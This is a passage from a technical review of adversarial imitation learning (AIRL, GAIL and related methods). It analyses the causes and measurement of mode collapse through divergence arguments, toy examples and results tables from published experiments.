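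The last experiments measured imitation without changing the environment. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained with TRPO on the true reward. Since transfer didn't matter here, the main version of AIRL used a state-action reward.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
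| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| Trajectory-based GAN | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Random actions | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

AIRL and GAIL perform similarly, with AIRL ahead on Pendulum and Half-Cheetah and GAIL ahead on the ant and, barely, on Swimmer. Fu and colleagues took this as evidence against the common belief that learning a reward is a less efficient way to imitate. They also found that the trajectory-based GAN was hardly better than random actions on Swimmer. A discriminator trained on whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor signal, which explains why AIRL uses single steps even though the theory is neater for trajectories.

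On Half-Cheetah, restricting the reward to states cuts AIRL's score from about 101% to 67% (state-only row), on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert scores 100%. The state-only version therefore suits users who want a reward that works in other environments, but users who want the closest imitation are better served by the unrestricted one.

All of these scores are average returns, so they leave open whether any of the policies had suffered mode collapse.

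## Why adversarial training can narrow behaviour

Researchers have proposed several causes for mode collapse in AIRL and its relatives. The policy may be minimising a measure of mismatch that penalises missing modes only lightly. The alternating updates may never converge. The policy may stop trying a behaviour and so stop learning about it. The discriminator may supply a poor reward. These causes can occur together in one training run, but each has different effects, so experiments can in principle distinguish them.

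### The divergence

Both KL divergences belong to a larger family, the *f-divergences*. For an expert distribution $p$ and a policy distribution $q$, each member has the form

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[f(u)\big]\quad\text{with } u=p(x)/q(x),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives forward KL, and $f(u)=-\log u$ gives reverse KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, is also a member. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, and Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, separately worked out which divergence each imitation method minimises.

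For AIRL the derivation takes two lines. Let $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ be the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy. An ideal discriminator outputs $D=d_E/(d_E+d_\pi)$, so the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$ equals $\log d_E-\log d_\pi$. Averaged over the policy's own steps, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\big[\log d_E-\log d_\pi\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_E).$$

A policy that maximises AIRL's reward therefore minimises reverse KL, as Ghasemipour and colleagues showed.

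An example from Ke and colleagues illustrates why this might narrow behaviour. A driver passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. Suppose the car's sideways position follows an equal mixture of $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$, where $N(m,v)$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, but the policy can produce only a single normal distribution. That distribution can be centred on one peak or spread across both.

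| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N(3,1)$: one peak | 8.3 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| $N(0,10)$: both peaks and the gap | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Reverse KL is lower for the single peak. Its value there, 0.69, is $\log 2$ because the policy is twice as likely as the expert to be at the peak it covers, and the other peak barely affects an average over the policy's behaviour. Forward KL is much lower for the wide distribution, which has the same mean and variance as the expert's. But the wide policy spends about 25% of its time within one unit of the centre, where the tree is, compared with about 2% for the expert. Ke and colleagues therefore recommend reverse KL. They think imitating one way round the tree is often enough, and that a policy that averages the two will crash.

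Researchers disagree about whether GAIL's objective, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, encourages collapse. Ke and colleagues found that it tends to spread the policy across modes, as it does in the table. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, partly blame it for collapse because half of it averages over the generator's own output. A small problem from Ke's group helps to explain the disagreement. The expert takes action *a* or *b* with equal probability and never takes *c*. The policy must be one of three: always *a*, always *b*, or a mixture that takes *a* and *b* equally often but sometimes takes *c*. Forward KL selects the mixture and reverse KL selects a single action. Calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence shows that it favours the mixture when the mixture takes *c* less than half the time and a single action otherwise,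 so whether GAIL's objective favours collapse depends on how often the mixture takes *c*.

All these comparisons involve policies that cannot match the expert. Reverse KL favours narrow policies among these, but it doesn't make a narrow policy optimal when the policy can reproduce the expert's full range of behaviour. In that case, every one of these divergences is zero at the expert's behaviour and positive everywhere else. The divergences also have no other local minimum in the space of occupancy measures, because they are convex on the set of possible measures. Ho and Ermon point out that linear constraints define this set and that each measure in it belongs to exactly one policy.

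Many robot policies output a single normal distribution in each state, like the policy in the table, but such a policy can still go left on some trips and right on others. Random noise nudges the car slightly left or right at first, and later actions, which depend on where the car now is, carry it further in that direction. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained policies with a reverse-KL objective to match hand-drawn target distributions of states, and a simulated point reproduced targets with several peaks. This result is evidence against the idea that reverse KL by itself causes collapse.

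Ghasemipour's team also tried to test the effect of the divergence directly. Their algorithm FAIRL keeps AIRL's discriminator but changes the reward so that its average equals the negative of the forward KL. On four simulated walking and running tasks, both FAIRL and AIRL beat behavioural cloning by a wide margin. With four demonstrations of the ant, FAIRL scored 6607, AIRL 6024 and cloning 82. The team concluded that the advantage over cloning came from matching the states the expert visits. They could neither support nor reject the hypothesis that a mode-seeking divergence helps, and noted that a proper test needs demonstrations with several modes.

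FAIRL is also a poor test of what forward KL would do about a lost mode. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) separates estimating the ratio $d_E/d_\pi$ from turning it into a reward. Suppose the expert goes left or right equally often at a fork, and the policy goes left 99% of the time. With $\ell=\log(d_E/d_\pi)$, the usual formulas give the following rewards. GAIL has two rows because two versions of its reward are in use.

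| Method | Reward formula | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | $\ell$ | −0.68 | 3.91 |
| GAIL, $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | 0.41 | 3.93 |
| GAIL, $\log D$ | $-\log(1+e^{-\ell})$ | −1.09 | −0.02 |
| FAIRL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | 0.34 | −195.6 |

AIRL and both versions of GAIL give the neglected direction a higher reward. FAIRL gives it a large negative reward, so a policy update on that reward makes going right even rarer. FAIRL's average reward equals minus the forward KL, which is a mode-covering divergence, but reinforcement learning treats the reward as fixed while it changes the policy, so the update need not reduce the divergence. Differentiating the forward KL itself would give a reward of $e^\ell$, which is 50 for going right.

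*f-GAIL* (2020) learns the divergence during training instead of using one chosen in advance. If the divergence is the main cause of collapse, either changing it or giving the policy enough capacity to represent the expert should widen the policy's behaviour. If the policy still collapses when it can represent everything the expert does, the training process is the cause.

### The game

A policy and a discriminator can fail to reach a solution even when one exists and both follow their gradients exactly. The simplest example has one player choosing a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ small and another choosing $y$ to make it large. The solution is $x=y=0$, where neither gains by moving. With simultaneous gradient steps of size $\eta$, the updates are

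$$x\leftarrow x-\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\eta x,$$

and the squared distance from the solution becomes $(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$. Every step moves the pair further away. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of $1.01^{50}\approx 1.64$ in 100 steps, and the path spirals outwards. A smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it.

AIRL alternates its updates, so the second player responds to the first player's new position. On the objective $xy$, alternating updates circle the solution within a bounded distance without ever converging, and each lap takes about 63 steps at $\eta=0.1$.

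The product $xy$ is an unfavourable case because it has no curvature in either variable. AIRL trains its discriminator by logistic regression, which does have curvature, and this damps the cycling. Suppose the expert goes left or right equally often, the policy has one adjustable probability and a GAIL-style discriminator has one adjustable number. Near the solution, 100 simultaneous updates with a step size of 0.1 shrink the distance to the solution to roughly 13% of its starting value. So an adversarial objective does not always make training cycle. The outcome depends on how quickly each side moves relative to the other.

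At the same fork, a policy that changes too fast can fall into mode cycling. If the policy only goes left, the ideal discriminator outputs $0.5/(0.5+1)=1/3$ for left and 1 for right, so the reward sends the policy right. If the policy then maximises that reward completely, it only goes right, the two outputs swap, and the next update sends it back to the left.

Training can converge if the updates are smaller. Suppose each round multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta\times\text{reward})$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With AIRL's reward and an ideal discriminator, every round multiplies the log-odds of going left by $1-\eta$, which shrinks them towards zero when $\eta$ is between 0 and 1.

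| Round | Share going left, $\eta=0.5$ | Share going left, $\eta=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 75% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 63% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 57% | 0.06% |

Any $\eta$ below 2 leads to an even split, and any larger value makes the swings grow. Long tasks lower this limit. If ten more steps follow the fork on each road, each step has the same imbalance between expert and policy, so the difference in total reward is eleven times as large and the limit on $\eta$ falls from 2 to about 0.18.

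The roads after the fork also complicate something from the one-state example, where AIRL's learned function $f$ stayed at the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities while the policy changed. With several states, setting AIRL's discriminator equal to the ideal one gives

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $d(s)$ is how often each visits the state. The second term changes whenever the policy's routes change. If the policy crowds onto the left road, $f$ falls there and rises on the right road. The target is fixed only once the policy visits states as often as the expert does.

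Ghasemipour and colleagues, using the argument from the original GAN paper, show that their general version of AIRL converges to the expert's occupancy measure if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round. In practice, training stops before the discriminator reaches its optimum, and it updates the parameters of a neural network, which makes the problem non-convex. *f-IRL* (2020) describes the convergence guarantees of GAIL and similar methods as poorer than those of a method that computes the gradient analytically. Ke and colleagues prove a global performance guarantee for a method that can keep querying the expert, and state that neither GAIL nor their own adversarial algorithms have one.

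They also ran into this problem in their experiments on simulated robots. The plain versions of their reverse-KL method and GAIL learned very slowly because training got stuck at several saddle points, where the gradients vanish even though the policy hasn't matched the expert. They got past these by making the true reward 20% of the training signal, which isn't possible in an actual IRL problem because the true reward is unknown.

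The discriminator's reactions can nevertheless help to counter collapse. Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, define collapse in their robot experiments as copying only a part of the demonstrated motion that earns a high reward. They argue that a discriminator that keeps learning will eventually reject that part, forcing the policy to try something else. The same mechanism produces cycling, so it ends collapse only if the policy keeps the old behaviour when it adds the new one.

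If the adversarial game causes the narrowing, missing routes should reappear later in training, and policies saved at different times should together cover more of the expert's range than any one of them does. Slower policy updates should also reduce the narrowing. If a policy loses a route and never returns to it, the loss has another cause.

### What the policy never tries

The updates in the last table used the rewards for both directions, whichever way the policy had been driving. But a reinforcement-learning policy learns from the trips it has made, so a high reward for going right affects it only when it goes right.

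At this fork, the standard policy gradient with respect to the log-odds of going right is the probability of going right, times the probability of going left, times the reward for right minus the reward for left. Here is how it changes as the policy goes right less often, assuming an ideal AIRL discriminator.

| Probability of right | Reward for going right | Average pull towards right | Chance that 100 trips include one to the right |
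|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.20 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.9 | 0.045 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 6.2 | 0.0069 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 8.5 | 0.00092 | 1% |

As the policy takes the road less often, the reward for taking it grows only logarithmically, while the probability of collecting that reward falls in proportion, so the training signal towards the road almost vanishes. At a probability of exactly zero, there is no signal. A collapsed policy can therefore stay collapsed for a long time even though its reward function is correct and a better policy exists.

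The problem is worse when a behaviour takes several unusual actions in a row. If a route needs five turns and the policy has a 10% chance of taking each one, it completes the route once in 100,000 trips on average. A discriminator that scores single steps may help by rewarding the early turns, but the policy still has to reach the later turns to learn that they are rewarded.

AIRL's entropy term works against this narrowing. At the fork, $f$ is $\log 0.5$ for both roads, so the learned reward does not favour either. Only the entropy term, $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, pushes the policy towards the road it takes less often. Without that term, chance differences between batches of trips could shift the policy to one road and leave it there.

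Shi and colleagues used the same kind of objective to generate text and give a helpful way to read it. If $R(\tau)$ is the reward of a whole sequence and $q$ is the policy's distribution over sequences, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(\tau)]+H(q)=-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_R)+\log Z,\qquad p_R(\tau)=\frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}.$$

Maximising reward plus entropy therefore means matching the distribution $p_R$ that the reward defines, with all its modes. Shi's group argues that this should ease mode collapse, partly because $p_R$ is never exactly zero, whereas a finite data set contains no examples of most sequences. The point about zeros is weak, because the two-peaked mixture in the tree example is never zero either, and a policy that could not match both peaks still minimised reverse KL by covering one. The entropy term does make the full distribution optimal for a policy that can represent it.

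This incentive is small, though, because a choice between two roads, made once per trip, adds at most $\log 2\approx 0.69$ to the entropy of the whole trip, however long the trip is. Errors in the learned reward, by contrast, add up at every step. Suppose trips last 1,000 steps and the discriminator's reward for the right-hand road is too low by 0.001 per step. The error totals 1 over the trip, and a policy that perfectly maximises reward plus entropy goes right on 27% of trips. If the error is 0.005 per step, the share falls to 0.7%. The policy can also gain entropy by varying its steering slightly on the left-hand road, without ever taking the right-hand one.

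If sampling is the cause, giving the policy some experience of the lost behaviour should bring it back without any change to the reward. One could start some episodes on the right-hand road, or first train the policy by behavioural cloning so that it starts out using both roads. Shi and colleagues pretrained their generator by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning for text, and found that stability and performance depended on how long they pretrained it. Fifty passes through the data worked best for sequences of 20 tokens, and ten passes for sequences of 40. This fits the sampling explanation but does not prove it, because pretraining also affects how easily the discriminator can tell generated text from real text.

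### The discriminator's own failures

So far the discriminator has been ideal. A real one has limited capacity and limited data, which changes what the policy is minimising. Ke and colleagues start from a general inequality:

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q)\;\ge\;\max_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{p}[T(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[f^*(T(x))].$$

Here $T$ is any function that the discriminator can represent, and $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. The two sides are equal only if the discriminator can represent $f'(p/q)$ exactly. Otherwise, the policy is trained to lower an estimate that may be well below the real divergence. For instance, a discriminator that receives only a car's speed and its distance from the kerb may be unable to distinguish an expert who uses two roads from a policy that uses one. The estimated divergence is then zero, so training cannot lower it further.

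Sampling error adds to this. Ke's group compared divergences estimated from samples with the true values on small problems where they could compute both. For forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, the policies with the best estimates often had true divergences much higher than estimated. For reverse KL, the function that the discriminator must learn is unbounded, so an accurate estimate may need exponentially many samples.

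A discriminator can also be so good at separating expert from policy that its output *saturates*, giving every policy step nearly the same penalty. Li and colleagues explain that the penalty then doesn't show which changes would bring the policy closer to the expert. They made their demonstrations by carrying Solo 8, a small four-legged robot, through motions such as a backflip by hand. Saturation is more likely when demonstrations seem out of reach early in training, because the policy's attempts look nothing like them. Saturation generally stops learning, but it narrows behaviour when it affects some modes more than others. If one part of the motion is easy to copy and the policy is far from matching the rest, it can improve its reward only on the easy part.

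A small set of demonstrations may omit some of the expert's behaviour. A route that drivers take on 5% of trips has a 60% chance of being absent from a random sample of ten trips, and an 8% chance with 50 trips. If it is absent, the discriminator will attribute the route to the policy, and training will remove it. A flexible discriminator can also memorise the recorded steps. It then rewards closeness to those particular examples and classifies variation as fake, even when the expert would have produced it on another day.

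Irrelevant cues can also narrow behaviour. Suppose the drivers who took the riverside road had older GPS units, which rounded positions to the nearest ten metres. The policy's simulator doesn't round. The discriminator can then easily detect the policy's riverside trips, however realistic the driving, while its motorway trips can pass as real, so the policy learns to take the motorway instead. Robot demonstrations can contain such cues too. When a person carries a robot to demonstrate a jump, its joint angles differ from those of a robot jumping by itself. Li's group gave their discriminator only the movement, tilt and height of the robot's body.

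If these failures cause collapse, it should depend on the discriminator's inputs and the number of demonstrations. Removing a misleading input or collecting more trips should restore lost modes, even if the divergence and policy updates stay the same. An experiment testing this would need to keep the speed of the policy's updates fixed, because a weaker discriminator also changes how the policy and discriminator train against each other.

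### What collapse does to the reward

Someone who only wants a policy may accept a narrow one that does the task well. In IRL, a narrow policy also damages the learned reward, because the discriminator raises or lowers $f$ only where it has samples. This leaves four kinds of region.

| Who visits the region | What training does to $f$ there |
|---|---|
| Expert and policy | Balances the two pressures, so $f$ reflects how often each goes there |
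| Expert only | Raises $f$ with nothing to stop it except limits on the network |
| Policy only | Lowers $f$ in the same way |
| Neither | Nothing directly; the network extrapolates |

Collapse moves much of the expert's behaviour from the first row to the second. Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator using policy samples kept from the previous 20 rounds. This can delay the move, but only for behaviour the policy tried within those rounds.

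Kang makes the corresponding theoretical point that the learned function can be read as the expert's advantage only if the policy has matched the expert and the discriminator is at its optimum. Otherwise, it reflects the current stage of the adversarial game. Even with a perfect match, the data do not constrain $g$ in states where no recorded transition starts, or the potential $h$ in states where none ends.

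The fork shows how misleading such a reward can be. Suppose each road has ten steps after the fork with no further choices, both roads end at the same place, and training stops when the policy goes left on 99% of trips. An ideal discriminator then gives $f=\log(0.5/0.01)\approx 3.9$ for each step on the right-hand road and $f=\log(0.5/0.99)\approx -0.7$ for each step on the left. Over ten steps without discounting, the total reward is about 46 higher on the right-hand road. Keeping only $g$ does not change this difference, because the potentials cancel on roads that share their start and end. A new policy trained to its optimum on this fixed reward would go right on practically every trip, although the expert had no preference and the original policy almost always went left.

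## Where collapse has been observed and how it was measured

Most published scores for AIRL and GAIL could not have revealed a collapse. In the usual benchmark, researchers train one expert policy by reinforcement learning on a simulated robot, record its behaviour as the demonstrations, and compare the imitator's average return with the expert's. If the expert always runs with the same gait, the imitator has almost no variety to lose. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL this way. Ke and colleagues did the same in their robot experiments, although they were mainly interested in behaviour with several modes, and they note that such demonstrations have only one.

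Average return can hide mode collapse even when the demonstrations are varied. Suppose drivers use three routes equally often and earn returns of 10, 9 and 8 on them, an average of 9. A policy that uses only the best route averages 10, so it appears to beat the drivers. To detect the collapse, researchers need demonstrations with known variety and a measure of which behaviours the policy reproduces. Several groups ran experiments with both in 2017.

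### Behaviours that disappeared

Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) provide the clearest evidence in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*. They combined demonstrations of several behaviours into one unlabelled set and shuffled the state-action pairs. Their policy received an extra random input, the "intention", which it could use to choose between behaviours. Their method added a reward for making the intention easy to infer from the behaviour, a remedy discussed in the next section. The baseline was GAIL without that reward, so the policy could ignore the intention.

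In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm moves to one of several targets. Walker-2D is a two-legged robot, and the humanoid has 17 degrees of freedom.

| Task | Demonstrated behaviours | GAIL baseline | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 2 targets | 1 target | Both targets |
| Reacher | 4 targets | 2 targets | All 4, or 2 when the intention was a continuous number |
| Walker-2D | Running forwards, running backwards, jumping | Jumping only | All three, close to the experts |
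| Humanoid | Running forwards, running backwards, balancing | Balancing only | Forwards and balancing close to the experts, backwards worse |

For Reacher, Hausman and colleagues plotted where the arm stopped for each value of the intention, showing directly which targets the policy had lost. For the other robots, they plotted the reward for each intention value during training. They also plotted these rewards for Reacher with two targets, and report that the baseline learned to reach only one of them, whatever the intention, which looks like a lasting loss rather than mode cycling.

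The behaviour the humanoid kept, standing upright, is arguably the easiest of the three. That would fit the explanation that a policy stops trying difficult behaviours before it learns them. But the experiment didn't vary exploration, the discriminator or the speed of the updates separately, so it doesn't show what caused the collapse.

### Behaviours that blended

Other GAIL policies mixed behaviours together. The first experiment in *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) used a point moving in a plane at constant speed, with unlabelled demonstrations of three different circle-like paths. GAIL produced circular paths but didn't separate the three kinds. Behavioural cloning drifted away from the demonstrations.

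Li, Song and Ermon then recorded a person driving in TORCS, a racing-car simulator. In one task, the driver overtook another car on the left or on the right, producing 80 trajectories of 100 frames each. The GAIL policy overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left once it was past. They believe this happened because the discriminator evaluates single state-action pairs, so the policy only has to match most of those pairs and can do so without producing a trajectory that resembles any whole demonstration.

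A policy can match the demonstrations perfectly step by step and still fail this way. Suppose half the drivers take the motorway to a bridge and then a tunnel, while the other half take the riverside road to the same bridge and then a hill road, and all four roads are equally long. A policy whose only input is its current position can't base its choice at the bridge on how it got there. If it picks each road with equal probability before and after the bridge, it makes every turn exactly as often as the drivers do, so its occupancy measure matches theirs and the best step-by-step discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. But half of its trips pair the motorway with the hill road or the riverside road with the tunnel, which no driver did.

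The evidence about collapse in "InfoGAIL" consists of plotted trajectories. Its numerical scores measure other things, including the distance driven before a collision and how accurately the method's inferred code sorts the expert's own steps into left and right overtaking (81.9%, compared with 50% by chance). The accuracy score measures whether the method can recognise the two manoeuvres, not how often its policy performs each.

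In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) used much more varied data. They trained 60 policies for a two-legged walker, with target speeds from 1 m/s backwards to 3 m/s forwards and various odd movement styles, and recorded 20 ten-second episodes from each. GAIL, trained on all 1,200 episodes, blended different behaviours and showed much less diversity. They judged this from video, and say that adversarially trained models are not easy to assess quantitatively.

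Wang and colleagues measured their own method, which gives the policy and discriminator a summary of the demonstration to imitate. They compared the walker's average speed with the demonstrated speed across 660 trajectories. Speed is a useful proxy, but it can't distinguish between equally fast gaits. In a second experiment, with a humanoid and six movement styles, they counted how often the robot fell over, a measure that could miss a collapse of all six styles into one steady walk.

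A more recent survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), still lists demonstrations with several modes as a key limitation of GAIL. It describes the resulting collapse as averaging over strategies, which fits the overtaking car better than the Reacher arm. Hausman's arm reached only one of its two targets, whereas averaging would have made it stop between them. A policy that drops a behaviour can still be safe, but blending two may produce actions no expert would take.

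These 2017 experiments all used GAIL as the baseline, so they are only indirect evidence about AIRL. AIRL shares GAIL's alternating updates and step-by-step discriminator, but its reward contains a full-strength entropy bonus. This may preserve more behaviours than GAIL's entropy bonus, which has an adjustable and often small weight.

### Experiments that changed the divergence

Ke and colleagues tested the effect of the divergence on problems small enough to calculate exactly. Besides the three-action problem described earlier, they used a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the centre. The expert's demonstrations had several modes. They enumerated every policy in their chosen class, computed how often each visited every state-action pair, and picked the one with the lowest divergence from the expert. Under reverse KL, the chosen policy followed one of the expert's modes. Under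 forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it interpolated between modes, which Ke and colleagues classify as unsafe. When they trained policies by gradient steps instead, again only reverse KL produced a single mode.

These tendencies matter only when no available policy can match the expert. They also conflict with a simple reading of Hausman's results, because GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence but kept only one behaviour on three of the four tasks. Knowing which divergence a method minimises is therefore not enough to predict whether the trained policy will drop behaviours or blend them.

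Ke's group compared reverse KL with GAIL on larger simulated robots. The two earned similar returns on three tasks, and reverse KL earned higher returns on three others. Ghasemipour and colleagues also used return to compare AIRL with FAIRL, so neither comparison measures how much of a varied set of demonstrations the policies would reproduce.

### Repeating part of one motion

Li, Vlastelica and colleagues, in 2022 experiments on the robot Solo 8, tried to keep the policy from copying only part of a demonstrated motion. They recorded 20 hand-held demonstrations each of a leap, a wave-like gait, standing up on the hind legs and a backflip. They compared the robot's movement with the recordings using dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences by stretching or compressing their timing and then adds up the remaining differences. A lower total means a closer match.

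| Motion | Least-squares discriminator | Wasserstein discriminator | Robot standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 155 | 132 | 216 |
| Wave | 231 | 247 | 460 |
| Standing up | 678 | 351 | 494 |
| Backflip | 814 | 477 | 878 |

The two discriminators use different loss functions, which the next section discusses. With the least-squares loss, the robot's attempt to stand up was further from the demonstrations than not moving at all. But these distances don't show which parts of a motion were missing, and a saturated discriminator that stopped all learning could produce similar numbers. The alignment could also skip elements and match the end of one sequence to an earlier point in the other, so a partial copy may still get a small distance.

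Li's group tested their explanation by giving the discriminator 2, 4 or 8 consecutive observations. They expected a longer window to make it harder to score well with one short fragment. With simulated demonstrations of standing up, longer windows tended to speed up learning and slightly raise the return. With the hand-held demonstrations, they found no clear pattern, and a longer window sometimes made learning fail. These mixed results are weak evidence that collapse was the problem. A more direct test would divide the backflip into phases, such as take-off, rotation and landing, and count how often the robot completes each.

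### Early text generation

Shi and colleagues introduced a recall score to the study of collapse in text. Their 2018 experiments included 80,000 training captions and 5,000 test captions from COCO, a data set of captioned images. They used BLEU, which scores a text by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Forward BLEU measures precision by scoring the generated captions against the test captions, and backward BLEU approximates recall by scoring the test captions against the generated ones. The results below are for sequences of up to four words, with SeqGAN and LeakGAN as the adversarial baselines.

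| Source of captions | Forward BLEU (precision) | Backward BLEU (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.498 | 0.551 |
| SeqGAN | 0.511 | 0.513 |
| LeakGAN | 0.699 | 0.549 |
| Shi's IRL method | 0.586 | 0.660 |
| Real captions | 0.598 | 0.649 |

LeakGAN's captions resemble the test set more than real captions do (higher precision) but cover less of it (lower recall). Shi's group suspects mode collapse, in which the generator repeats safe patterns and misses many others. Low recall alone doesn't demonstrate collapse, because clumsy text also shares few phrases with real captions. Maximum likelihood has nearly the same recall as LeakGAN, even though its objective heavily penalises omissions. LeakGAN's combination of very high precision and low recall is stronger evidence.

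The IRL method did well on both scores, but this doesn't confirm Shi's explanation, which is that the method eases collapse because $p_R$, the distribution defined by the learned reward, is never zero. If a sentence's reward is 20 below another's, $p_R$ gives it a nonzero probability that is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times smaller, and reverse KL still heavily penalizes the generator for producing it. A neural discriminator that outputs probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 doesn't impose an infinite penalty either. Also, the better $p_R$ fits the data, the closer it is to the target it replaces.

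The comparison also changed several other things. The IRL method rewarded every word, added an entropy term and updated its reward model ten times as often as its generator. Shi's group credits the word-by-word rewards for the method's success on synthetic data. A test of the argument about zeros would have to keep those features fixed and change only the target distribution.

The synthetic test has a further problem. A randomly initialised network generated the training sequences, so the researchers knew the probability $p(x)$ of every sequence and could score a generator $q$ by the average of $-\log p(x)$ over its output. On sequences of 20 tokens, the IRL method scored 6.913, LeakGAN 7.038 and maximum likelihood 9.038, where lower is better. But this score can be rewritten as

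$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+H(q).$$

A generator can therefore improve its score by reducing its entropy. If it always produced the most probable sequence, it would get the best possible score, better than the real data's 5.750.

### Comparing the measures

Suppose drivers use four routes equally often, every route earns the same return, and four policies imitate the drivers. For each policy, the last column below shows the sum, over all routes, of the smaller of two probabilities: that the drivers take the route and that the policy does. The sum is 100% only when the two distributions are identical.

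| Policy | Return, relative to drivers | Demonstrated routes ever taken | Entropy over routes | Shared probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on each route | 100% | 4 of 4 | 1.39 | 100% |
| 97% on one route, 1% on each of the others | 100% | 4 of 4 | 0.17 | 28% |
| 50% on each of two routes | 100% | 2 of 4 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 25% on each of four new routes | 100% | 0 of 4 | 1.39 | 0% |

A count of labelled behaviours is easy to interpret, and Hausman's Reacher results come close to one. But someone must label the behaviours first, and the second policy counts as covering all four routes even though it rarely takes three of them. The count also depends on how many trips researchers sample. In 100 trips from that policy, they would see all four routes only about 25% of the time.

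Entropy can be measured without labels, but it can't distinguish demonstrated variety from new variety, so it gives the first and last policies the same score. Researchers must also choose what to measure the entropy of. In the InfoGAIL driving experiments, each policy added noise of a fixed size to its actions, so its action entropy would have stayed the same even if the car had stopped overtaking on one side.

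Recall-type scores compare the policy with the demonstrations directly, and they can work without labels given a good measure of similarity. They need to be paired with a precision score, because a policy that wanders everywhere will eventually cover every demonstrated route. They also need to compare whole trips, because the policy that switched roads at the bridge would score perfectly if only single steps were compared.

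A policy's response to its intention input is a less reliable measure of collapse. Hausman and colleagues also trained a policy with two intention values on demonstrations that all reached a single target in the same way. The policy learned a different path for each value, which made it more varied than its expert. It would therefore score well on a measure of diversity but not on a comparison with the demonstrations.

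## The case for keeping the adversary and stabilising it

Supporters of adversarial imitation accept that it is unstable but regard the instability as an engineering problem. They think the advantages of retraining a discriminator against the current policy justify the effort of stabilising training.

### What the adversary contributes

With an adversary, nobody has to specify in advance which differences between expert and policy matter. For example, the driver who passes a tree on either side has a sideways position that follows an equal mixture of $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$. A researcher who compared only means and variances would accept a policy that follows $N(0,10)$, because both distributions have mean 0 and variance 10. An ideal discriminator would output about 0.03 at the centre, where the tree is, and so penalise the policy for driving there.

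A discriminator also needs only samples of the expert's behaviour. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't need the expert's advice in new states, and it doesn't need the expert's action probabilities. It can even work without the actions. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that demonstrations containing only states worked almost as well as those that also included actions. Chirra and colleagues give this flexibility as one reason to stabilise adversarial methods instead of replacing them.

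The discriminator's training data change with the policy. If a taxi policy starts using a street that no driver took, its trips there become examples of non-expert behaviour in the next round, and the reward on that street falls. A reward learned once from the drivers' trips would have to extrapolate to that street.

This also limits how much a policy can gain from a trick. Suppose the drivers in the demonstrations cut across a petrol-station forecourt on 2% of trips. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's reward for doing so is 0.69 if the policy does it on 1% of trips, zero at 2% and −3.2 at 50%. If the reward were fixed at 0.69, a policy that maximised it would cut across on every trip.

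### The argument from econometrics

Econometricians often work with models they can simulate but whose likelihood is hard to compute. In the simulated method of moments, they choose summary statistics, called moments, and adjust the model until its simulated moments match those in the real data. The result depends on which moments they choose and how heavily they weight each one.

Adversarial training contains this kind of matching as a special case. Let $\Delta$ be the vector of differences between real and simulated moments, and $W$ a matrix of weights. *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions* (2018) considers a discriminator that can output only a weighted sum of the moments, with weights $\omega$ that satisfy $\omega^\top W^{-1}\omega\le 1$. The best such discriminator achieves

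$$\max_{\omega}\;\omega^\top\Delta=\sqrt{\Delta^\top W\Delta},$$

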